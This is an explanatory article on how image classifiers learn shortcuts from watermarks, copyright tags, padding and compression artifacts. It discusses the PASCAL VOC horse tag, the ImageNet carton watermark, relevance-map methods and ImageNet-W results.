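# Watermarks, Embedded Text and Image Acquisition Artifacts as Shortcuts in Image Classifiers

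## How a classifier comes to use marks instead of objects

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes a horse detector that relied mainly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset had such a tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the detector's output changed from "car" to "horse".

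An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "aeroplane". It learns to do this from images that people have already labelled. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the scores agree well with the labels. The label "horse" doesn't indicate which pixels show the horse, so the model can use any pattern that regularly appears with horses. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives this loose definition of the task as one reason models learn the wrong patterns, and adds that training tends to favour patterns that are simpler or less noisy. A text tag in the same typeface and the same corner is both simpler and less noisy than a horse, which can appear in many colours and poses.

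An artifact is a feature of an image that comes from how someone made, sourced or processed the image, rather than from the object shown. An artifact shortcut is a learned rule that predicts a class from an artifact because the two occur together in the training data. Artifact shortcuts are one kind of shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a model that recognises cows by the grass they stand on, which is a shortcut but not an artifact shortcut, because the grass was in front of the camera.

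Artifacts and classes often occur together because they share a cause, such as the image's source. Suppose one photographer supplies many of the horse pictures and stamps a name on all of them. The name then predicts horses, although neither causes the other. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally: an unobserved variable C influences both an input feature X and the label Y, which makes X informative about Y. In causal statistics, the confounder is C, here the photographer. Many machine-learning papers call X the confounder instead, so in work on images the word usually means an artifact correlated with the class through a common cause. The 2024 survey recommends against this looser usage, but it is widespread.

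Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. He was right only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was responding to small changes in people's posture and tension (Beran, 2012, *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*). A Clever Hans predictor, named after him, is a model that gives right answers for a reason its makers would reject.

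### Why the usual test does not catch it

Developers usually test a classifier by collecting one pool of pictures, splitting it at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. Statisticians call the held-out part independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training set. This test can expose a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on an artifact. If 20% of the horse pictures in the pool carry a tag, then about 20% of the horse pictures in the test set carry it too, so spotting the tag also raises the test score.

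Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The pictures can be sorted correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. All three would also work on a test set with the same layout, so such a test cannot show which one a network has learned. The simple network that the researchers trained had learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes.

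Clark and colleagues measured the same effect with a watermark. They took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and laid a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen dog picture as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat picture (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Models trained on these pictures scored 0.92 on held-out pictures watermarked in the same proportions, while models trained and tested on clean pictures scored 0.90. Anyone choosing by test score would therefore have picked the models that used the watermark. On pictures where half of each class carried the watermark, those models' score dropped to 0.79.

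Invisible artifacts can have the same effect. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, using 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied how often images received their own class's settings. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme. Accuracy on the original test images fell noticeably only when the link was strong.

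A test set from a different source can reveal a shortcut if the artifact is absent from it or appears with different classes. A second collection that includes the same photographer's images will have the same tag, so it may not reveal the shortcut.

### Three routes into an image

Some artifacts are in images before anyone collects them into a dataset. Photographers print copyright tags, online shops overlay watermarks, and hospital staff place markers in the field of an X-ray. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from the hospitals it had been trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely from the share of patients there who had it. Such marks are easy to see, but people rarely look through a whole dataset. A popular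 benchmark of 9,963 images contained horse photos with copyright tags, and no one remarked on them.

Other artifacts enter during preparation, when someone crops, resizes, sharpens or compresses the pictures, or adds a border. Even a step applied to every image alike can favour one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this in a neural network that accepted only square inputs, for which they had padded the pictures. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly a uniform blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

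The remaining kind of mark comes from the device that captures the image. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) distinguishes processing parameters, which people can still change after capture, from acquisition parameters, which the camera and its settings fix at capture. The acquisition parameters are the camera's manufacturer and model, exposure, aperture, sensor sensitivity and focal length. In medical imaging, the scanner leaves these traces. They are often imperceptible to people.

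Better data collection would help with some of these routes more than others. The 2024 survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only from sampling. A photographer's tag belongs to the second group, and adding pictures from many more sources would weaken the correlation. Camera settings are harder to place. Stojnić and colleagues found that, in a large collection of captioned web images, pictures about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures about plots of land. Photographers presumably use longer lenses at football matches, in which case a larger and fairer sample would contain the same correlation.

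### What a tag on one horse in five is worth

A short calculation shows why a rare mark can matter so much. Suppose that a collection has 20,000 images, 5% of which show horses, and that 20% of the horse images and 0.1% of the others carry a tag. The counts are as follows.

| | Tag | No tag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Other | 19 | 18,981 | 19,000 |

Of the 219 tagged images, 200 (about 91%) show horses. The tag is 0.20 / 0.001 = 200 times as common in horse images as in other images, so seeing it multiplies the odds of "horse" by 200, from 1:19 (the 5% prior) to 200:19.

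The absence of a tag is worth almost nothing. It multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.999, or about 0.8, and moves the probability of "horse" from 5% to 4%. A model that answered "horse" only when it found a tag would miss 800 of the 1,000 horses. Its accuracy would be 95.9%, hardly better than the 95% of a model that never answered "horse" at all. Most of the horse examples thus still call for some other rule, and this is why an artifact usually works beside valid features and does not replace them. (There is a less welcome possibility. The 2024 survey notes that very large models may simply memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut. An ordinary test set would expose that failure, since such a model would do badly on new horses without tags.)

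A model that has learned what horses look like can still come to rely on the tag. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a two-dimensional example. Two groups of points differ only in height, and a simple classifier learns a horizontal line between them. Some points of one group are then shifted to the right, which represents adding an artifact. The original line would still separate the groups perfectly, but training now produces a tilted line, because using the artifact lets the classifier fit the labels with more confidence. The classifier still gets every point right, but it is now sensitive to an artifact it did not need.

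The odds also explain how a tag can make a model classify a car as a horse. Suppose the shapes in a picture leave only a 1% chance of a horse, or odds of 1 to 99. If the model treats the tag as independent evidence, the odds rise to 200 to 99, and "horse" becomes the more likely answer at about 67%.

Experiments confirm that classifiers combine valid and invalid evidence. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and placed a watermark in a random corner of varying shares of the zebra pictures. When a quarter of the zebra pictures had the watermark, accuracy on clean and watermarked test sets differed by only 3.6 percentage points, although per-pixel importance scores were already high on the watermark at a share of about 15%. The animals' eyes also remained important.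 At higher shares the gap widened, eventually to 50 points, at which point the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every other picture as a horse. These thresholds come from one small two-class dataset and probably do not apply to others, but the gradual start and later collapse are what one would expect from the arithmetic.

### Relevance maps and tests by editing

Accuracy figures alone will seldom reveal a mixture like this, so researchers look at individual decisions. An attribution method is a procedure that gives each input pixel a score for its part in the model's output. A relevance map, also called a heatmap, is the picture made of those scores: it has the shape of the original image, with the pixels that counted most standing out. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model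 layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Their version preserves the total, so that the pixel scores R add up to the model's output f for the image x:

Σ R(pixel) = f(x)

If the score for "horse" is 10 points and the pixels under the tag together receive 7 of them, the map will show a bright patch in the corner and little on the animal.

A bright patch is a reason for suspicion, and how much it proves is disputed. A more direct check is an insertion and removal test, in which the researcher adds an artifact to an image, or takes it out, and measures how the prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both. Cutting the tag from horse pictures significantly weakened their detector's decision, while a second model that looked at horse and rider was virtually unaffected. Anders and colleagues turn the insertion half into a number. If h(x) is the clean image x with the artifact added,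 the model's sensitivity S to the artifact is the average size of the change over all clean images:

S = average of |f(h(x)) − f(x)|

Insertion is usually easier than removal, since an opaque watermark has destroyed whatever lay beneath it and the experimenter must invent a replacement.

An unfamiliar mark can change a model's output even if the model has learned nothing about it, so a change alone does not prove a shortcut. When Clark and colleagues added the watermark to half the test pictures of each class, the score of models trained only on clean pictures fell from 0.90 to 0.87. The test is more convincing when predictions move towards the class that carried the mark in training, and when a comparison model or a neutral edit shows no such movement. It also requires the researcher to know or guess which artifact to edit.

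### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An attack that uses an adversarial example looks similar to one that exploits an artifact shortcut. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered to make a trained model misclassify it. Anders and colleagues describe the alteration as computed for that one image and ineffective on others. An artifact shortcut is something the model learned from its training data, and it affects any picture that contains the artifact.

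Backdoor attacks also teach a model to link a mark with a class. In the classic form, an attacker adds a small trigger, such as a grey patch, to training images from many classes and changes all their labels to a single target, say "aeroplane". The trained model then classifies any image with the patch as an aeroplane. In a picture of a frog relabelled "aeroplane", the patch is the only evidence for the label, so the model has to learn to let the patch override everything else. When an artifact occurs naturally in aeroplane pictures, the aeroplane is also evidence for the label, and the mark ends up with a much weaker influence.

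Not all backdoors involve changed labels, however. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) separates these "dirty-label" attacks from "clean-label" ones, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and the attacker designs the trigger to interfere with the model's internal representation. The main distinguishing feature of a backdoor is then the intent to control the model's answers. A deliberate mark can also have a harmless purpose. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds a watermark to photographs of celebrities and links its opacity to whether the person is smiling, in order to have a known shortcut to study. For someone inspecting a dataset, the practical difference is how much the affected images stand out. A patched frog is easy to notice among aeroplanes, but a tagged horse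 still resembles the other horses in its class. A method that Anders and colleagues found to pick out classic backdoors perfectly did little better than chance on artifacts.

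## The copyright tag on the horse photographs of PASCAL VOC

The tagged horse pictures belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark whose labels record which of 20 kinds of object each photograph shows. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers gathered the photographs automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues discovered the tags almost a decade later, when they compared two kinds of classifier on the 2007 test pictures in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016). One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, a standard technique before deep networks took over. The Fisher vector model relied on the tag.

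### From photograph to score

The Fisher vector classifier works in a fixed series of steps, and only the last one uses the labels. The software first shrinks the photograph until its longer side is at most 480 pixels and converts it to grey. It then computes SIFT descriptors, each a list of 128 numbers recording how strongly, and in which directions, the brightness changes within a small patch. The patches lie on a dense, regular grid over the whole picture and come in four sizes. Principal component analysis then shortens each list to 80 numbers by keeping the directions in which the data vary most.

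The next step compares these descriptors with a vocabulary of typical patches. The vocabulary is a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the descriptors of the training set as coming from 256 overlapping bell-shaped clouds. One cloud might collect patches of grass, for instance, and another the strokes of printed letters. Each cloud k has a weight π, a centre μ and a spread σ. The model gives a descriptor l a share γ in each cloud, and the classifier computes three quantities from it:

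weight: (γ − π) / √π

mean: γ · (l − μ) / (σ√π)

variance: γ · ((l − μ)² / σ² − 1) / √(2π)

Here π is the cloud's weight. The weight term is a single number and the other two terms have 80 numbers each, which makes 161 per cloud and 41,216 for all 256 clouds. Averaging each number over all the descriptors in an area gives that area's Fisher vector, which roughly measures how the patches there differ from those in the dataset as a whole.

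Averaging discards information about where things are in the picture. To recover some of it, the classifier uses a spatial pyramid, computing one Fisher vector for the whole picture, one for each of three horizontal strips and one for each of four quadrants. The eight vectors together contain 329,728 numbers. After normalisation, a linear support vector machine multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "horse". Each of the 20 classes has its own independent support vector machine, so a photograph can be classified as both "horse" and "person".

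The pyramid makes a small mark in a corner easier for the classifier to use. A tag that fills 1% of a photograph fills 4% of the bottom-left quadrant, and the support vector machine has a separate set of weights for that quadrant.

### Carrying the score back to the pixels

LRP's conservation rule requires the relevance R in each layer to sum to the total relevance in the layer above, all the way back to the pixels.

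Σ R(layer k) = Σ R(layer k + 1)

Suppose that input i contributes an amount z_ij to unit j, and that the contributions to this unit add up to z_j. Lapuschkin and colleagues used two rules for dividing the unit's relevance R_j. The epsilon rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] · R_j

The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

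R_i = Σ_j [α · z⁺_ij / z⁺_j − β · z⁻_ij / z⁻_j] · R_j, with α − β = 1

If a unit with relevance 5 has three inputs that contribute 4, 2 and −1, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives them relevances of 4, 2 and −1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the values used for the deep network, the alpha-beta rule gives them 6.67, 3.33 and −5. Both sets add up to 5, but the second makes the evidence for and against stand out more. A large ε breaks the conservation rule. At ε = 100, one of the settings tried in 2016, the three inputs would receive only 0.24 in total. A map made with a large ε can still show where relevance is concentrated, but its pixel scores no longer add up to the classifier's output.

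Researchers had already applied LRP to older classifiers that count typical patches, but that version assumed mostly non-negative contributions. Fisher vectors contain many negative ones, so the 2016 paper introduced a new procedure. It begins at the support vector machine. Each of the D numbers in the normalised vector φ(x) receives its own term in the score, plus an equal share of the constant b:

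R_d = w_d · φ(x)_d + b / D

The epsilon rule then passes R_d down to the descriptors, in proportion to what each descriptor added to that number. Finally, each descriptor's relevance is spread evenly over all the pixels in its patch. This makes the maps coarse, so they can show that a corner mattered but not which letters in it did.

To check that the maps identified regions the classifier relied on, the researchers replaced image regions with random noise, starting with the most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

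### Equal scores for different reasons

The PASCAL VOC benchmark scores a model by average precision. For horses, this means ranking the test pictures from highest score to lowest, calculating at each horse picture the share of pictures up to that point that show horses, and averaging these shares. A model that ranks every horse picture above every other picture gets 100%. The Fisher vector classifier scored much lower than the deep network overall, but almost the same on horses.

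| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 6.32 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 24.46 |
| Sofa | 49.31% | 49.48% | 0.17 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | 12.13 |

(The 2016 paper has 55.99% for the Fisher vector's mean, evidently a misprint, since its figures for the individual classes average 59.99%.)

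A small difference between the two models doesn't by itself point to an artifact. They also tie on sofas, where both do badly. The relevance maps made the horse result suspicious. On a tagged horse picture, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the tag in the bottom-left corner. The classifier's average map over many horse pictures was also bright in that corner. The researchers then checked the photographs and found the tags at the bottom or bottom left, in both the training and test sets. The tagged pictures came from a single horse-themed image collection.

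The tag cannot account for most of the classifier's 80.45% average precision on horses. A detector using only the tag would rank the tagged fifth of the horses first and the rest at random, for an average precision of around 30%. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that many of the untagged photographs came from show-jumping tournaments, and that the classifier gave high relevance to the hurdles and fairly little to the animals. When they later clustered the relevance maps for horses, hurdles and tags formed separate groups.

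The 2016 paper also measures how much each model relies on context, but this measure alone would not have revealed the reliance on the copyright tag. It divides the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's annotated bounding box by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, this ratio was 1.08 on boats, which it recognised largely by the water, and 0.40 on horses. The average over its 20 classes was 0.43, so the horse ratio did not stand out. One likely reason is that a tag covers few pixels and appears in only a fifth of the horse photographs, so averaging dilutes its relevance across the other pixels outside the box and across the untagged photographs.

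### Removing and inserting the tag

Besides examining relevance maps, whose value as evidence was challenged again in 2026, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier then no longer detected a horse. The strong relevance in the corner of its map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's prediction and map did not change. In 2019, they repeated the removal on another horse photograph, with the same result for the Fisher vector classifier.

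For the insertion test, Lapuschkin and colleagues placed a sports car on a green meadow. The horse detector correctly rejected this picture until they added the tag. They summarise the result as a change from "car" to "horse", which is slightly loose, because the car detector could still accept a picture that the horse detector accepts.

Together, the two edits are strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag shows that it was necessary for the decision on those photographs, and inserting it shows that it could make the classifier label a picture with no horse as a horse. The meadow may have contributed, since grass is common in horse pictures and the car picture may already have been close to the threshold. Inserting neutral text in the same corner would have been a useful control.

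These edits involve only a few photographs, so for evidence from the whole test set, Lapuschkin and colleagues split the horse pictures into those with a tag and those without. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both groups. This comparison is weaker evidence than an edit because pictures from one collection may resemble each other in other ways. However, if the tagged horses had simply been easier to recognise, the network should have done better on them too.

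### Why only one of the two models used the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons. The spatial pyramid makes the classifier more likely to concentrate on whichever part of the picture best predicts the label. The VOC 2007 training set is small and not very varied, which makes accidental correlations more useful. The network, by contrast, had already been trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so it already had features that responded to the look of horses and mainly had to connect them to a new label. The researchers also suggested in 2016 that a network trained on many classes at once favours combinations of natural image features over something as simple as copyright text.

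These explanations are plausible, but the comparison wasn't designed to test them. The models also differed in several other ways, most seriously in their training pictures. The Fisher vector classifier learned from the training part of VOC 2007, while the network learned from 11,530 photographs in the 2012 edition. If the horse pictures in that edition carry no tags, the network could not have learned this shortcut from them, and its lack of response to the tag is weak evidence about deep networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted tags in the 2007 edition only. They found little difference between the two editions in how often classes appear together, but nobody appears to have published a count of tags in the 2012 photographs. Someone could settle the question in an afternoon by checking the corners of those horse pictures.

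The network also received smaller images, 256 pixels on the longer side compared with up to 480 for the Fisher vector classifier, so the lettering of a tag was about half as tall. The 2016 paper attributes the network's failure to use the texture of sheep's wool to low resolution, and the same explanation could apply to small print.

Cropping may have hidden the tag as well. To make each picture square, the researchers repeated its border pixels until it measured 256 by 256. They trained the network on crops of 227 by 227 pixels from the four corners and the centre, but computed its relevance maps from the centre crop alone. That crop loses 14 or 15 pixels on every side. With a landscape photograph in 4:3 format, it removes only padding from the bottom, so most of a tag would probably survive. A portrait photograph has no padding there, so the crop removes almost 6% of the picture's height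 from the bottom. A single line of text along the lower edge could disappear entirely, and the map cannot show relevance for pixels outside the crop. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) similarly describes web addresses and timestamps in the corners of some ImageNet pictures as unlikely cues, because centre-cropping usually discards them.

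Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) later removed one of these differences in *How Much Can I Trust You?* by training VGG16, a 16-layer neural network, on VOC 2007 itself. They scaled the shorter side of each photograph to 224 pixels and took random square crops. To see how certain an explanation was, they repeatedly switched off random parts of the trained network and computed a relevance map for each version. For each pixel, they kept the 5th-percentile value, which is positive only if about 95% of the versions gave that pixel positive relevance. On a tagged horse picture, the watermark in the bottom-left corner still had high relevance. A follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), shows the same pattern on two photographs.

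| | Fisher vector | Network of 2016 | VGG16 of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training pictures | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | VOC 2007 |
| Input size | Longer side up to 480 pixels | 227-pixel crops | 224-pixel crops |
| Earlier training | None | ImageNet | Not stated |
| High relevance on the tag | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect of removing the tag | Horse no longer detected | No change | Not tested |

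The VGG16 result rests on maps of a few photographs, so it is weaker evidence than the original edits. Still, it makes it hard to argue that deep networks are immune to the tag, or that crops of this size always hide it. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) reports that an anomaly detector, a different kind of network, also picked up the horse watermarks. This evidence doesn't depend on LRP, because the network itself outputs a grid of scores for different regions of the picture, which are summed to give its overall score.

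This evidence supports some of the researchers' explanations better than others. The small and uniform training set looks like a good explanation, because a network trained on the same pictures seems to have learned the same shortcut. The spatial pyramid probably helped the Fisher vector classifier, but it can't be essential if VGG16 learned the shortcut without one. Retraining the classifier on whole-image vectors only would measure the pyramid's effect. The effect of training on ImageNet is harder to judge. It may well have made the network less reliant on the tag, but it didn't prevent shortcuts in general, since the same network came to use the padding around aeroplanes. The difference in training pictures could explain the original contrast by itself, and until someone checks the 2012 photographs, there is no good reason to prefer an explanation based on the models' design.

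### Errors in later accounts

In the original comparison, the neural network was the model that did not rely on the watermark, although people often retell the story as one about a neural network that recognised horses by it. That description fits the VGG16 of 2020 better, but nobody has reported removing the tag from that model's input.

The Fisher vector model was a strong model of a well-known type, but Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it themselves, using a publicly available toolkit and settings that others had published. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless describes it as "the winning method" of the PASCAL VOC competition. Four-fifths of the benchmark's horses had no copyright tag, and the classifier could not have reached an average precision of 80.45% without ranking most of them well. The paper's prediction that models of this kind "will certainly fail" in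 the real world, where horses carry no copyright sign, is therefore too strong for this one. The model would be more likely to fail on a horse standing in an empty field, with no hurdle or rider nearby.

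## Watermarks in ImageNet and the carton class

The neural network in the horse comparison was first trained on ImageNet, which has watermarks of its own. The best known are in the class "carton", where many training pictures show a cardboard box with a line of Chinese characters across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there. The pictures therefore probably come from suppliers' web pages, and the link between cartons and Chinese text exists on the web as well as in ImageNet.

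### Three watermarks and their effect on VGG-16

Anders and colleagues had described these pictures two years earlier. They sorted the relevance maps of a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet into groups and inspected the outlying groups. Besides the Chinese characters, they found the web shop Alibaba's mark at the bottom right of pictures in many classes, including "carton", and a watermark at the bottom left of some "garbage truck" pictures.

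To measure each mark's effect, the researchers copied it from an affected image and blended it into all the validation images. They tested a version of the network that they had fine-tuned on 100 of the 1,000 classes. The Chinese characters clearly lowered its accuracy, but the Alibaba and garbage truck marks had little effect.

The Alibaba result makes sense because the mark appears in many classes, so it barely helps a network predict which class a picture belongs to. The mark is also small and close to the edge, and Anders and colleagues suggest that random cropping during training often cut it off.

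They were more surprised by the garbage truck result, because the relevance maps had shown high relevance on the watermark. Both findings can be right. Inserting the mark into pictures of other things tests whether it can outweigh the other evidence in them. A mark might add a little to the "garbage truck" score when a truck is present, and so stand out on a relevance map, but be too weak to make the classifier label a dog as a garbage truck. Removing the mark from the truck pictures would test its contribution more directly.

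### How ImageNet-W works

Li and colleagues turned the carton watermark into a test for any ImageNet classifier. They call the shortcut their own discovery, although Anders and colleagues had already published it. They suggest that the watermark escaped notice partly because of its position. The horse tag was in a corner, far from the horse, so a bright patch there on a heatmap was suspicious. The Chinese characters lie across the carton itself, so a bright patch over them looks like a sign that the network has found the box.

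None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. This gap was a clue that the network relied on the watermark, but low accuracy on one class can have many causes, and cartons are easy to confuse with other containers.

The ImageNet-W test set adds a watermark to every picture in the ImageNet validation set. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, six characters in all. It is white and half transparent, so each pixel under a stroke moves halfway to white, for example from a brightness of 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the font size is 36, and the text starts 1% of the way across and 40% of the way down. The six characters are about 216 pixels wide, so they span almost the full width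 of the picture. The position is measured on the picture as the model receives it, so cropping cannot remove the watermark.

Li and colleagues' two main measures are the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the carton gap, which is the rise in accuracy on pictures of cartons. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a changed prediction on one carton picture can shift the carton gap by 2 percentage points. They also measure how much the watermark raises the average probability that a model gives to "carton" across all the pictures.

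### Results by architecture and pretraining

The watermark lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on carton pictures from 48% to 88%. The model labelled watermarked pictures of a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark as "carton", though it had classified them correctly without the watermark. Every other model in the comparison also lost accuracy overall and gained it on cartons, but the changes were often much smaller. The table gives a selection of the results, with changes in percentage points.

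| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Overall change | Carton gap | Average "carton" probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3, ImageNet | 74.6% | −20.7 | +44 | +2.94 |
| RegNet 32gf | ImageNet labels | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | +3.74 |
| RegNet 32gf | SEER, 1 billion Instagram pictures | 83.3% | −6.5 | +18 | +0.56 |
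| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 81.0% | −6.7 | +26 | +0.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3, ImageNet | 76.6% | −16.0 | +22 | +1.97 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| ViT-H/14 | MAE, ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | +0.43 |
| ViT-H/14 | SWAG, 3.6 billion Instagram pictures | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | +0.35 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's web pictures | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| ViT-H/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B web pictures | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |

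ResNet and RegNet are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. The ViT models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate. MoCo v3, MAE and SEER are ways of training on pictures without labels. A model trained this way still needs some training on ImageNet's labels to name the classes. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions and can classify ImageNet pictures "zero-shot", by comparing them with the class names.

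The average loss across models is 10.7 points in the latest version of the paper, from March 2023, though a later paper cites 10.6. The average depends on which models the researchers included, so the results for individual models are more useful.

Transformers trained on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy than the convolutional networks, but their carton gaps were about as large. Using a transformer doesn't guarantee a small drop in accuracy, as the ViT-B/16 trained with MoCo v3 shows. Pretraining on far more pictures reduced both the accuracy drop and the carton gap for RegNet. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and extra data can help but that neither closes the gaps.

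Li and colleagues tested four pretrained SWAG models with both linear probing, which trains only a new last layer on ImageNet's labels, and fine-tuning, which trains the whole network. Fine-tuning gave the larger carton gap each time: 30 points against 22, 24 against 18, 20 against 6, and 18 against 8. This suggests that some of the shortcut comes from the final training on ImageNet's own cartons. Fine-tuning also gave the smaller loss of overall accuracy in all four cases, so the carton gap and the overall loss evidently measure different things.

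### What the accuracy loss measures

Much of the lost accuracy does not come from images being misclassified as "carton". For the CLIP model trained on OpenAI's data, overall accuracy fell by 4.4 points while the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01, so nearly all of its new errors must have been in favor of other classes. A line of text across a picture hides details and adds edges, and some classes, such as "web site", are legitimately associated with text.

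Li and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50, which helps to separate the shortcut from this general disturbance.

| Overlaid text | Overall change | Carton gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Chinese numerals from one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
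| Latin letters from a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |

English and Arabic text lowered accuracy by about 6 to 8 points but hardly helped the network to recognise cartons. Japanese text lowered accuracy the least but still had a carton gap of 18 points. The carton gap is therefore a better measure of the shortcut than the drop in accuracy.

The content of the watermark matters to some extent, although the researchers conclude that only its presence does. The network doesn't need the particular words on the training pictures, but two Chinese texts in the same font had very different effects. It seems to respond to rows of dense, square characters, which would explain why Korean worked better than Chinese numerals, which have few strokes. Li and colleagues chose the version that had the largest effect on ResNet-50, so their comparison between models may exaggerate how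 much worse that network is than the others.

CLIP's carton gap of 12 to 16 points has attracted interest because zero-shot CLIP is not trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, and offer them as the explanation. They call this the first real-world example of a shortcut in a dataset of billions of images.

The evidence for that claim is limited, since a gap of 12 points is a net gain of only six carton pictures. When the researchers repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test pictures with only ten cartons, two CLIP models showed no gain, although the probability they assigned to "carton" on those pictures rose by 4 and 9 points. CLIP probably associates the watermark with cartons, but weakly. The evidence for ResNet-50 is much stronger. On ImageNetV2, it lost 26 points of accuracy overall but recognised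 seven more of the ten cartons.

A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures had the largest carton gap, 52 points. Altering textures is meant to make networks rely more on shape, but it leaves the shapes of the watermark's characters intact and sometimes makes them stand out more. Li and colleagues named their paper after this effect, in which suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when it happens.

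### Sensitivity in other classes

Classes other than "carton" also respond to Chinese text. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested all 1,000 outputs of 20 popular networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to vision transformers. They took 1,000 sample pictures, discarded two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four watermarked copies of the remaining 998, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and Arabic numerals. Each watermark consisted of seven random symbols at a random position.

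For each output, they calculated the AUC (another name for the AUROC that Clark and colleagues used), here for telling watermarked pictures from clean ones. A value near 1 means that the watermark reliably raises the score for the class, and a value near 0 means that it reliably lowers it. To treat both directions alike, the researchers defined a sensitivity d from the AUC value A:

d = max(A, 1 − A)

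An output with A = 0.05 thus has a sensitivity of 0.95, because it reliably goes down when the watermark appears.

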